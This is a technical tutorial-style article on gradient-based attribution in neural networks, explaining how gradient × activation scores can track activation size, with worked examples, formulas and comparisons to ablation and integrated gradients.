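# Gradient-based attribution and activation magnitude: why saliency rankings can follow activation size, and how to test for it

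## Activations, gradients and importance scores

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of a neural network contributed to a particular output. The output might be an image classifier's score for "dog" on a photograph, or the probability a language model gives to the next word "Paris". An attribution method assigns every part a number, and researchers usually read the numbers as a ranking of importance. The methods are popular because one forward and one backward pass through the network are enough to score every part at once.

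Many importance scores multiply the size of a component's activation by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to changes in that activation. If activations vary in size much more than gradients do, the product can rank components in nearly the same order as activation size alone. A researcher could then get almost the same ranking without computing any gradients.

### A unit, its activation and its gradient

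A unit is any part of the network that receives an importance score. It can be an input pixel, a neuron, a channel (a grid of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in an image) or an attention head (a component that moves information between words in a language model). Its activation, a, is the value it takes on a given input, and its activation magnitude is the absolute value of a. Its gradient, g, is the rate at which a chosen output changes as the activation changes, with the rest of that layer fixed. The output must be a single number, such as the score for "dog" or the difference between the scores of two candidate next words.

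Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments and no network at all. A linear model predicts total capital after ten years:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradients are the coefficients, 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Suppose the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The total comes to $115,000, with $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. These products of gradient and activation show where the money came from, and they rank the first investment higher. Its gradient is almost ten times smaller than the second's, but its activation is a hundred times larger, so ranking by activation alone gives the same order as ranking by the products.

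### The family of scores

The plain gradient is the oldest of these scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of an image by the absolute value of the derivative of the class score, taking the largest value across the colour channels. A pixel ranks high if a small change to it would change the class score a lot. This method does not multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness, but brightness can still affect the gradient indirectly, because the gradient of a nonlinear network depends on the input.

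Gradient × activation multiplies an activation a by its gradient g. For input pixels, it is usually called gradient × input. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, observed that multiplying by the input improved saliency maps considerably. The product has a precedent in statistics, where people debug linear models by looking at each coefficient times the value of its variable.

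Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) drew that comparison in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and then showed where the product breaks down. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both the plain gradient and gradient × input give x no credit, although x alone raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline value a′ (a black image, say) and averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the actual value:

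integrated gradients = (a − a′) × average of g along the path

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. The average slope is ½ and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which is correct. The scores of all inputs always add up to the difference between the output at the actual input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that integrated gradients reduces to gradient × input if one uses a baseline of zero and evaluates the gradient only once.

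Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) produces a coarse heatmap for an image classifier from the activations and gradients at a late layer. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each channel's activations and averages it over all positions in the image, which gives one weight per channel. It then multiplies each channel's activation map by its weight, adds up the maps, and sets negative totals to zero. Because a channel's weight is the same at every position, the activations determine where the heat appears, and their size also affects how much there is.

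Attribution patching, which comes from research on language models, uses two prompts that differ in some detail, such as a name. It multiplies a unit's gradient on one prompt by the difference between the unit's activations on the two. According to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, scoring all units together needs two forward passes and one backward pass. A unit with an activation of 300 on both prompts scores zero, however large its gradient. For one set of language-model units, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that between about 10,700 and 31,100 units per example get a nonzero score.

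| Score | Formula | Is activation size a factor? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | absolute value of g | No |
| Gradient × activation | a·g | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | (a − a′) × average g along the path | Yes, as distance from the baseline; with a zero baseline, the activation itself |
| Grad-CAM | sum over channels of (average g of the channel) × a, with negative totals set to zero | Yes |
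| Attribution patching | (a on the other prompt − a on this prompt) × g | Only through the difference between the two prompts |

*Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation* (2026) applied three of the scores to models that predict behaviour from brain scans. Integrated gradients and gradient × input correlated at 0.96 or higher in every configuration. The plain gradient's correlation with both was near zero or slightly negative, and it reached −0.35 with integrated gradients in one configuration. Integrated gradients and gradient × input both multiply by the same input values, which tends to make their scores correlate, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

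### Why the product estimates the effect of removing a unit

The direct way to measure a unit's importance is ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation, running the rest of the network again and recording how much the output changes. The simplest replacement is zero, but researchers also use the unit's mean activation or its activation on another input. Ablation scales poorly because every unit needs its own run. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, for a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

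Gradient × activation is a shortcut to the same quantity. Write f(t) for the output when the unit's activation is t and the rest of the layer stays as it was. The actual output is f(a), the output after zeroing is f(0), and the gradient g is the slope of f at a. For a smooth f, Taylor's theorem gives

f(0) = f(a) − a·g + ½·f″(ξ)·a²

where f″ is the second derivative, or curvature, and ξ is some point between 0 and a. Rearranging,

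f(a) − f(0) = a·g − ½·f″(ξ)·a²

The left side is exactly what the output loses when the unit goes to zero. Dropping the last term leaves a·g. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) derived this for hidden units in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, where they wanted to make a network faster by deleting its least useful channels. They dropped the last term mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and they took the absolute value of the product because they wanted to disturb the network as little as possible in either direction. They also considered ranking by mean activation alone, which is an activation ranking, because a feature detector with a small output probably has little to do with the task.

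In a linear model the curvature is zero, so the estimate is exact and zeroing the first investment costs $105,000. In any other model, the error for a given curvature grows with the square of the activation. The estimate is therefore least reliable for units with very large activations, which are the units at the top of a ranking dominated by activation size. Ancona and colleagues give an exact version of the formula, in which the effect of zeroing an input equals its value times the average slope between zero and that value. Gradient × activation uses the slope at the input's value instead of the average. This works if the slope hardly changes over that range and fails badly if the function has flattened out at the input's value.

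The approximation fails to varying degrees in real networks. Most of the measurements concern attribution patching, which uses the same approximation with an activation difference in place of a. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) plotted the estimates against the true effects of the same replacements, for connections between components, and found a fairly weak relation (R² = 0.27). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the unit. The curvature of the unit's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the error (0.04). The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Kramár and colleagues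 use the gradient estimate only to decide which units to test first, then run the real intervention on those.

### Sparse autoencoder latents

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers score the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE is a small network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activation vector from a much larger set of latents, most of which are zero on any given input. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) describes the usual form. An encoder turns the vector x into non-negative latent activations z, and a decoder sums one fixed direction per latent, each scaled by that latent's value in z. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of z. A latent's activation is its value in z, and its gradient is, by the chain rule, the layer's gradient projected onto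 the latent's decoder direction. Ablating a latent means setting its value in z to zero while keeping the part of x that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use the product form for latents, which they call features, weighting each link between two features by the source's activation times a derivative. Some researchers still use neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE latents and traced circuits through them with gradients.

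### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's coefficient measures how far two rankings of the same units agree over their whole length. One replaces each score by its rank and computes the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. Without ties this comes to

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

where n is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0. Swapping the top two units in a list of five gives 0.9. For a real case, *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compared gradient and ablation rankings of the 20 components of small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The coefficient was 0.72 when the task was to reverse a sequence and 0.27 when it was to sort one.

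Top-k overlap is the share of the first k units in one ranking that also appear among the first k in the other, so it does not depend on how the remaining units are ordered. With 10,000 units, two unrelated top-50 lists have 0.25 units in common on average, so even an overlap of 10% is far above chance. Top-k overlap and Spearman's coefficient can disagree sharply. For example, reversing the order of the first 100 units in a ranking of 10,000 leaves the old and new top-50 lists with no units in common, but Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings is still above 0.9999.

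### Two questions about a top-50 list

Suppose a researcher scores every unit in a model by gradient × activation and reports the top 50 as the units behind some behaviour. Would sorting by activation alone have given the same list, and does the gradient add any accurate information about the output?

*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) ranked the SAE latents of a vision model by a score that combines activation with gradient sensitivity. The latent in second place ranked that high mostly because of its mean activation of 239; by sensitivity alone it would have come 146th. The latent in first place had an even larger activation, 340, but would still have come third by sensitivity alone.

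It is tempting to treat the two questions as one, and to conclude that a list which matches the activation ranking must be worthless, or that a list which differs from it must contain real information about the output. Neither follows. Take two units with activations a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 2, and four possible outputs:

| Output | a·g for each unit | True loss from zeroing each unit | Same order as sorting by activation? | Does the gradient add anything true? |
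|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ + a₂ | 3 and 2 | 3 and 2 | Yes | No, activation already gives the right answer |
| a₁ − a₂ | 3 and −2 | 3 and −2 | Yes, by absolute size | Yes, that the second unit lowers the output |
| a₁ + 10·a₂ | 3 and 20 | 3 and 20 | No | Yes, the correct order |
| (a₁ or 1, whichever is smaller) + 0.25·a₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | No | No, it reverses the correct order |

A saliency ranking can be right or wrong whether or not it matches the activation ranking. With the output a₁ + a₂, the saliency ranking depends only on the activations and is perfectly accurate. In the last row, the gradient wrongly changes the order, because the output no longer responds to small changes in the first unit at its present value but would still fall if the unit went to zero.

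The two questions also need different evidence. To find out whether sorting by activation gives the same list, one can sort the units both ways and compare, using the activations and gradients already computed. This comparison can't show whether the gradient correctly predicts how the units affect the output. Testing that requires changing the units and measuring the output, or using a model whose correct answer is known in advance.

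## How activation size enters a gradient-based score

Gradient × activation multiplies two numbers, and either of them can decide the order of the units. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log|a·g| = log|a| + log|g|

Logarithms preserve order, so sorting units by log|a·g| = log|a| + log|g| gives the same ranking as sorting by |a·g|, with zero-score units at the bottom. Multiplying every activation or every gradient by the same nonzero constant adds the same amount to every log score, so the ranking depends only on how each factor varies between units. If the activations in a layer range from 0.1 to 1,000 and the gradients all lie between 0.01 and 0.03, activation size decides nearly every comparison.

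### The factor that varies more controls the ranking

Suppose log|a| and log|g| are independent across units, with standard deviations σa and σg. Their sum has variance σa² + σg². Its covariance with log|a| is σa², because the gradient term is independent of log|a| and contributes nothing. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

correlation of log|a·g| with log|a| = σa² / (σa·√(σa² + σg²)) = σa / √(σa² + σg²)

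The correlation with log|g| is σg / √(σa² + σg²) by the same argument, and the squares of the two correlations add up to 1. If both logs are also normally distributed, Spearman's coefficient is (6/π)·arcsin(r/2), where r is the ordinary correlation.

| σa | σg | Correlation of the score with log activation | Correlation of the score with log gradient | Spearman's coefficient, saliency against activation ranking |
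|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.30 |

The spreads in the top row are not extreme. With a standard deviation of 1.5 in natural logarithms, a unit one standard deviation above the average has about 4.5 times the typical activation. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is about 1.6. That difference in spread is enough to make a saliency ranking agree almost completely with the activation ranking, even though the formula treats a and g identically.

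Real activations and gradients need not be independent. If their logs correlate at r, the formula becomes

(σa + r·σg) / √(σa² + σg² + 2r·σa·σg)

With equal spreads, the score's correlation with log activation is 0.71 at r = 0, falls to 0.50 at r = −0.5 and rises to 0.87 at r = 0.5. With spreads of 1.5 and 0.5, the correlation hardly changes with r and is still 0.94 at r = −0.5. Dependence between the two factors therefore matters most when their spreads are similar.

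### A hidden unit has no natural scale

Hidden units, unlike pixels, have no fixed scale. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative values with zero. In these networks, one unit's activation can be made ten times larger without changing the network's output.

Take a unit with incoming weights w, bias b and outgoing weights v. On an input x its activation is ReLU(w·x + b), and it sends v·ReLU(w·x + b) to the next layer. Now multiply w and b by a positive number c and divide v by c. Because ReLU(c·t) = c·ReLU(t) for positive c, the next layer receives

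(v/c)·ReLU(c·(w·x + b)) = (v/c)·c·ReLU(w·x + b) = v·ReLU(w·x + b)

For every input, the rescaled neuron passes the same values to the next layer as before, so the network's output is unchanged. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives this proof for fully connected networks, and *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines the rescaling for any hidden neuron in a ReLU network.

The unit's activation has gone from a to ca. Its gradient g is the sum, over the neurons it feeds, of the outgoing weight times that neuron's gradient. The outgoing weights have been divided by c and everything downstream is unchanged, so g becomes g/c. The product of activation and gradient stays the same, since (ca)·(g/c) = a·g.

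For example, let a = 2, g = 0.3 and c = 10. Rescaling changes the activation to 20 and the gradient to 0.03, so their product stays at 0.6. Suppose a neighbouring unit has an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.1. The neighbour ranks higher by activation before the rescaling (5 against 2) and lower afterwards (5 against 20). The gradient ranking flips in the opposite direction. The first unit ranks higher by product both before and after, at 0.6 against 0.5. Of these three rankings, only the ranking by product is unaffected by the arbitrary choice of scale.

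In *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, Asiaee (2026) tested how much rescaling activations can disrupt a method that prunes a network by keeping the units with the highest activation variance. In a small image classifier with 256 units in its last hidden layer, Asiaee multiplied each unit's activation by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and divided its outgoing weights by the same factor. The method then selected half of the units in the original network and half in the rescaled copy. The overlap, meaning the number of units in both selections divided by the number in either, was 0.35, compared with about 0.33 for two random halves. With factors between 0.1 and 10, the overlap was 0.37. A score that multiplies the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights selected the same units in both networks every time.

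Training does not set scales at random, so two trained networks may differ much less than these copies. Weight decay, a common penalty on squared weights, pushes each unit toward the scale at which its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. But this effect comes from the training procedure, not from the function the network computes.

The agreement between a saliency ranking and an activation ranking also depends on how the units are scaled. In the top row of the table, the score correlates with log activation at 0.95. Multiplying the units by independent random factors from Asiaee's wider range leaves the scores unchanged but makes the activations vary far more, and the correlation drops to 0.47. Rescaling can also increase the agreement. On a given input, setting c = |g| for every unit with a nonzero gradient changes each activation to |g|·a and each gradient to 1 or −1,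 so the activation ranking matches the saliency ranking exactly. The correlation in a ReLU network therefore depends on its particular weights, and another network that computes the same function could give a very different one.

The exact symmetry does not hold for units with smoother activation functions such as GELU, which many transformers use, but it holds for the latents of a sparse autoencoder with a ReLU encoder. Multiplying a latent's encoder weights and bias by c and dividing its decoder direction by c leaves the reconstruction unchanged. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) remove this arbitrary factor by multiplying each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction. The rescaled activation measures how far the latent moves the model's internal state, so ranking latents by it is more meaningful than ranking them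 by raw ReLU activation.

Other changes that preserve the function can still affect the product, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several. Duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies turns a unit with a score of 0.6 into two units with scores of 0.3. Both may drop out of a top-50 list, although their activations are as large as before. Adding a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing effect also preserves the function. Its activation can be the largest in the layer, but its gradient and product are zero.

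### What the products add up to

A theorem of Euler's gives the total of all the products in a layer. Suppose that multiplying every input by c multiplies the output by cᵏ, so that f(cx) = cᵏ·f(x) for every positive c. Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree k. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and then setting c = 1 gives

Σ xᵢ·gᵢ = k·f(x)

where gᵢ is the gradient for input i. Gradient × input therefore distributes k times the output among the inputs.

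A ReLU network without biases has degree 1, meaning that multiplying every input by a positive factor c multiplies the output by c. Weights and ReLUs both preserve this factor. The products of each input and its gradient then sum exactly to the output. Biases break this equality because they don't scale with the inputs. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) prove in *LibraGrad* that adding each bias times its gradient makes the sum exact again. Their proof covers networks with convolutions, average pooling and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output).

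Scores can add up to the correct total and still be individually wrong. In the investment example, assigning half of the $115,000 to each investment would give the right total but the wrong amount for both. *MambaLIFT* (2026) therefore treats completeness as an accounting property and separately tests whether the scores match the effects of changing the input.

The total can also be too large. Attention in a transformer multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an input of 3 and weights of 4 and 5, so the query is 12, the key is 15 and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero would reduce the product by 180, but gradient × input gives 360. This is Euler's theorem with k = 2, because doubling the input quadruples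 the output. Edin and colleagues correct the overcount by halving the gradient at each such multiplication.

#### Directly before a normalisation layer

Transformers contain normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size. LayerNorm, a common version, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Language models usually apply a final normalisation just before computing the scores of possible next words. Multiplying the vector that enters this layer by any positive number doesn't change the normalised vector or the model's outputs, so the outputs are homogeneous of degree 0 in that vector.

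Because f(cx) = f(x), the products of activation and gradient sum to zero, by Euler's theorem. Differentiating the same equation with respect to x gives c·g(cx) = g(x), so a vector ten times longer has gradients ten times smaller. If one token's vector is much longer than another's but points in the same direction, its larger activations and smaller gradients cancel exactly in the product. There is no such cancellation between units within a single vector, because the vector's length scales all their gradients by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged.

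A two-unit example makes the zero sum concrete. Let f = x₁ / √(x₁² + x₂²), at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4:

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Product | True loss from zeroing | Product with the divisor held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 0.128 | 0.384 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 4 | −0.096 | −0.384 | −0.4 | 0 |

The output is 0.6, but the products sum to zero. Only x₁ appears in the numerator. x₂ affects the output only by making the vector longer, yet its score has the same absolute size as that of x₁. A unit can therefore rank high before a normalisation layer because it is large enough to shrink the other units' contributions. This effect is real, since zeroing x₂ would raise the output to 1, but it is different from contributing to the answer.

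Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the corresponding result for LayerNorm. Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and the total of the products before the layer is ε/(ε + variance) times the total after it. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, the total before the layer is about 0.001% of the total after it. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline do not easily avoid this problem, because nearly all of the change along the straight path from zero happens very close to zero, where evenly spaced steps can miss it.

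Ali and colleagues propose holding the divisor constant when computing gradients, as in the last column of the table, and treating attention weights the same way. The products then add up to the output again. Mehri and colleagues tested a similar repair on an image transformer by covering the regions ranked most important first and scoring how quickly accuracy fell. Averaged over four datasets, the repair raised the score of gradient × input only from 37.0 to 38.1, compared with 26.9 for random orderings, so restoring the total evidently did little to improve that method's ranking of image regions. A method that adds up such products over all layers and biases improved much more, from 48.1 to 62.8.

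#### Deeper in the network

The sum is exactly zero only directly before the final normalisation. At earlier layers, the skip connections make the output depend on the size of the running vector x. Each transformer block computes R(x) from a normalised copy of x and adds it to x, giving x + R(x). Doubling x leaves the normalised copy unchanged, so the block adds the same R(x). The result is 2x + R(x), which points in a different direction from x + R(x), so the output changes.

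When one block remains, the final vector is x + R, where x is the running vector and R is what the block adds. The products of this vector with the gradient g at the final layer sum to zero, so x·g = −R·g. Because R does not change when x grows, the products at the earlier layer also sum to x·g, and therefore to −R·g. In the example above, suppose the running vector is (3, 0) and the last block always adds (0, 4). The products over the running vector, 0.384 and 0, sum to 0.384. Doubling the running vector raises the output from 0.6 to 0.83.

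The sum is close to zero if the later blocks add little compared with what is already there, and can be far from zero if they add a lot. No such simple formula exists when several blocks remain, because the second block receives a mixture of the doubled vector and the first block's unchanged addition. In a bias-free ReLU network with skip connections, the degree remains 1 because x and R(x) both double.

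### Averages, absolute values and token positions

Researchers usually average a score over many inputs, and it matters whether they multiply before or after averaging. For any unit,

E[a·g] = E[a]·E[g] + cov(a, g)

where E is the average over inputs and cov is the covariance, which is positive if the gradient tends to be higher on inputs where the activation is higher. Multiplying a unit's average activation by its average gradient leaves out the covariance.

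For rarely active units, the covariance can make up nearly all of the score. Suppose a latent fires on one prompt in 100, with an activation of 50 and a gradient of 0.2, and on the other 99 prompts its activation is zero and its gradient is −0.01. The average of the products is 50 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.1. The average activation is 0.5 and the average gradient is −0.0079, so multiplying the averages gives about −0.004. This result is 25 times too small in magnitude and has the wrong sign, because the 99 prompts where the latent is inactive dominate its average gradient. In language models, Guo and colleagues found that the covariance was larger than the product of the averages for between 17% and 52% of the latents they selected, depending on the model.

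Grad-CAM deliberately drops a covariance of the same kind by giving each channel a single weight for the whole image. A channel can therefore receive a substantial total even if it matters in one corner of the image and is active in another.

Absolute values change a ranking more drastically. ReLU units and most sparse autoencoder latents are never negative, so the sign of a·g is simply the sign of the gradient. Adding up absolute products discards that sign. The table shows three units at four token positions:

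| Unit | Activations | Gradients | Sum of activations | Sum of absolute products | Absolute value of the summed products | Largest absolute product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10, 8, 6 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 34 | 17 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.5 each | 16 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| R | 0, 0, 0, 12 | 0.5 each | 12 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

P, Q and R each come first under one of the last three scores. The sum of absolute products gives the same order as the sum of activations because the gradients differ only in sign. The signed sum of products ranks P last because its effects at different positions nearly cancel. This signed sum is the first-order estimate of the effect of zeroing the unit at every position at once, so it is the right score for predicting that ablation. The sum of absolute products does not correspond to any single ablation.

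The gap between the absolute and signed sums widens with the length of the text. If a unit's products are 1 or −1 at random, their absolute values add up to 100 over 100 positions, but their signed sum is typically around 10 in size. A unit with a tenth of the activation and a consistently positive gradient of the same size has products of 0.1, which also add up to 10. Over 400 positions, the smaller unit typically has the larger signed sum, 40 compared with about 20. Its sum of absolute values is always a tenth of the larger unit's.

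Taking absolute values before averaging can be useful. Kramár and colleagues define a component's true contribution as the absolute value of its average effect, but their gradient estimate takes the absolute value on each pair of prompts and then averages. They do this so that estimates with opposite signs are less likely to cancel and hide an important component. As a result, components whose true effects do cancel rank too high. This is acceptable in their procedure because they check the highest-ranked components with real interventions, but the gradient ranking alone is a poor basis for a final list.

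### Where the first-order estimate fails

The results so far describe the product a·g and not the true effect of zeroing a unit. Dividing the estimate's leading error, ½·f″·a², by the estimate itself gives a relative error of about

|a·f″ / (2g)|

For the same gradient and curvature, a unit with ten times the activation has ten times the relative error. This ratio does not depend on the arbitrary scale of a ReLU unit, because multiplying a by c divides g by c and f″ by c². Zhang and Wang use the general version of this ratio as a warning signal because computing it requires no ablation. For Pythia-410M, a small language model, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

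#### Saturation

The estimate is too small if the output has already flattened out at the unit's current value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, looked for this in Inception, an image classifier. They scaled 30 images from black to full brightness and recorded the score of the top class. The score flattened out for every image, and for most of them at about 20% of full brightness. In a photograph of a camera, most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out parts of those regions raised the score for "reflex camera" slightly, from 0.994 to 0.997.

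If strong activations push the network into a region where its output is flat, large activations come with small gradients, and the correlation r in the log formula is negative. The saliency ranking then diverges from the activation ranking because the output has saturated, not because the strongly active units matter less. This happens in the earlier example, where the output stops rising once a₁ reaches 1.

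#### Attention

An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If one token already has nearly all the weight, small changes to its score have almost no effect on the weights. For example, if a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 7, the favoured token has a weight of 0.999, and the slope of that weight with respect to the token's score is 0.0009. If an intervention lowers the score by 10, the first-order estimate of the drop in weight is 0.009, but the actual drop is 0.95, about a hundred times as much.

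Kramár and colleagues found that the estimate missed many components for this reason, especially among the queries and keys that determine attention scores. Their correction computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Applying it to all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also correct for effects that nearly cancel. A component may raise the output directly by 1.00 and lower it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. They block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute estimates, so that a single accidental cancellation cannot hide a component. This takes one backward pass per layer.

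Attention can also hide a component's effect without saturation. Edin and colleagues consider a head that gives two tokens a weight of 0.5 each, where both tokens carry the same information. Removing one token's score moves all the weight to the other, so the head's output stays the same. The gradient with respect to each score is zero, which is correct for removing that score alone, but removing both would change the output. They therefore compute the gradient as if the attention weights were more evenly spread, to approximate the effect of removing several scores together. When Zhang and Wang judged this method by the effects of single components, it was significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This does not refute the method, since it aims at joint effects, but it would be the wrong choice for predicting single ablations.

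#### Corrections from curvature and from measurement

A more general repair is to estimate the missing curvature term and add it back. Zhang and Wang do this with one extra backward pass. They measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of all true effects. The table shows three of their cases, with the curvature correction applied once or in five smaller steps along the path to the new activation:

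| Model and task | First-order estimate | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name in a sentence | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, the same task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia-410M, the activation differences were so large that a single curvature correction overshot and more than doubled the error. For factual recall, none of the versions came close to the true effects. The correction can still improve the ranking of individual components. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the first-order estimate, and the correction moved it to 12th.

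*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* uses real interventions instead of curvature. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction, so the method measures a small sample of components exactly and adds the median error to every unmeasured estimate. It uses its remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates. Across three tasks on Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using every measurement on the largest estimates.

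However, adding the same number to every unchecked estimate can change their order only if they are ranked by absolute value. Correcting the order requires adjusting each component's estimate separately. In the same work, a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt, so adjustments learned from a few prompts can be reused on new ones. For factual recall, this removed 75% to 79% of the error in the components' average effects without any interventions on the new prompts.

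## Whether activation size belongs in an importance score

Correcting for curvature brings a score closer to the true effect of changing a unit's activation. But that effect usually depends on the activation's size, so even a perfect estimate can rank units in nearly the same order as activation size does. Whether that is a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to know.

### Sensitivity, contribution and specificity

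A researcher who asks which units matter may want to know how sensitive the output is to a unit, how much the unit contributed relative to a baseline, or whether the unit matters for this output rather than for every output. Take a linear image classifier with two units:

| Unit | Activation | Gradient, "dog" | Gradient, "cat" | Product, "dog" | Product, "cat" | Product, "dog" minus "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
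| A | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 3 | −1 | 12 | −4 | 16 |

The "dog" score is more sensitive to B, whose gradient is six times as large, but A contributed more to it, 50 compared with 12. A also added 50 to the "cat" score, so only B raised the "dog" score relative to the "cat" score.

Ancona and colleagues distinguish local from global attribution. A local attribution describes how the output responds to very small changes around the actual input, and the plain gradient is the standard example. It suits tasks such as finding the smallest change to an image that would fool a classifier. Activation size is irrelevant to that response, so it is a confound in a local attribution. A global attribution describes a feature's effect relative to a baseline. Gradient × activation, integrated gradients and ablation all measure this effect, so their scores should reflect the feature's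 distance from the baseline.

To test whether a unit is specific to one output, a researcher can score the difference between two outputs, as in the last column. A unit's activation is the same for every output, so only the gradient can show this specificity. Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, trained a linear classifier without biases on handwritten digits, so that the products of gradient and input add up exactly to each digit's score. For one image of a 6, they added up to 3.9 for "6", 3.3 for "4" and −15 for "1", all from the same pixel values. When there are many classes, one can subtract the average class score from each score before attributing it, as Hentschel (2026) does in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*. This doesn't change the predicted probabilities, because it shifts every class score by the same amount.

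### Why a contribution includes the activation

In a linear model w·x, as in the investment example, each product wᵢ·xᵢ is exactly how much the output drops when input i is set to zero, and the products add up to the output. The weights alone can't be the contributions, because the output changes with the input and the sum of the weights doesn't. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the linear case as the reason for multiplying by the input, although they also raise objections to doing so.

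Integrated gradients extends the argument to nonlinear models. Let the activations move in a straight line from the baseline a′ to their actual values a, as t goes from 0 to 1. Unit i travels a distance of aᵢ − a′ᵢ, so by the chain rule the output changes at the rate

df/dt = Σ (aᵢ − a′ᵢ)·gᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient at the current point on the line. Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 gives f(a) − f(a′) on the left and the sum of the integrated-gradients scores on the right, which is the completeness property. A gradient is a change in output per unit of distance, so the gradients add up to the total change only after multiplication by the distances.

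Sundararajan and colleagues considered completeness desirable when people use a model's output as a number, for example to estimate insurance premiums. They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies a short list of axioms, including completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, but they prove that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain other lists. One of these lists combines completeness with linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sums of their scores) and two further conditions. Such proofs persuade only people who already accept completeness.

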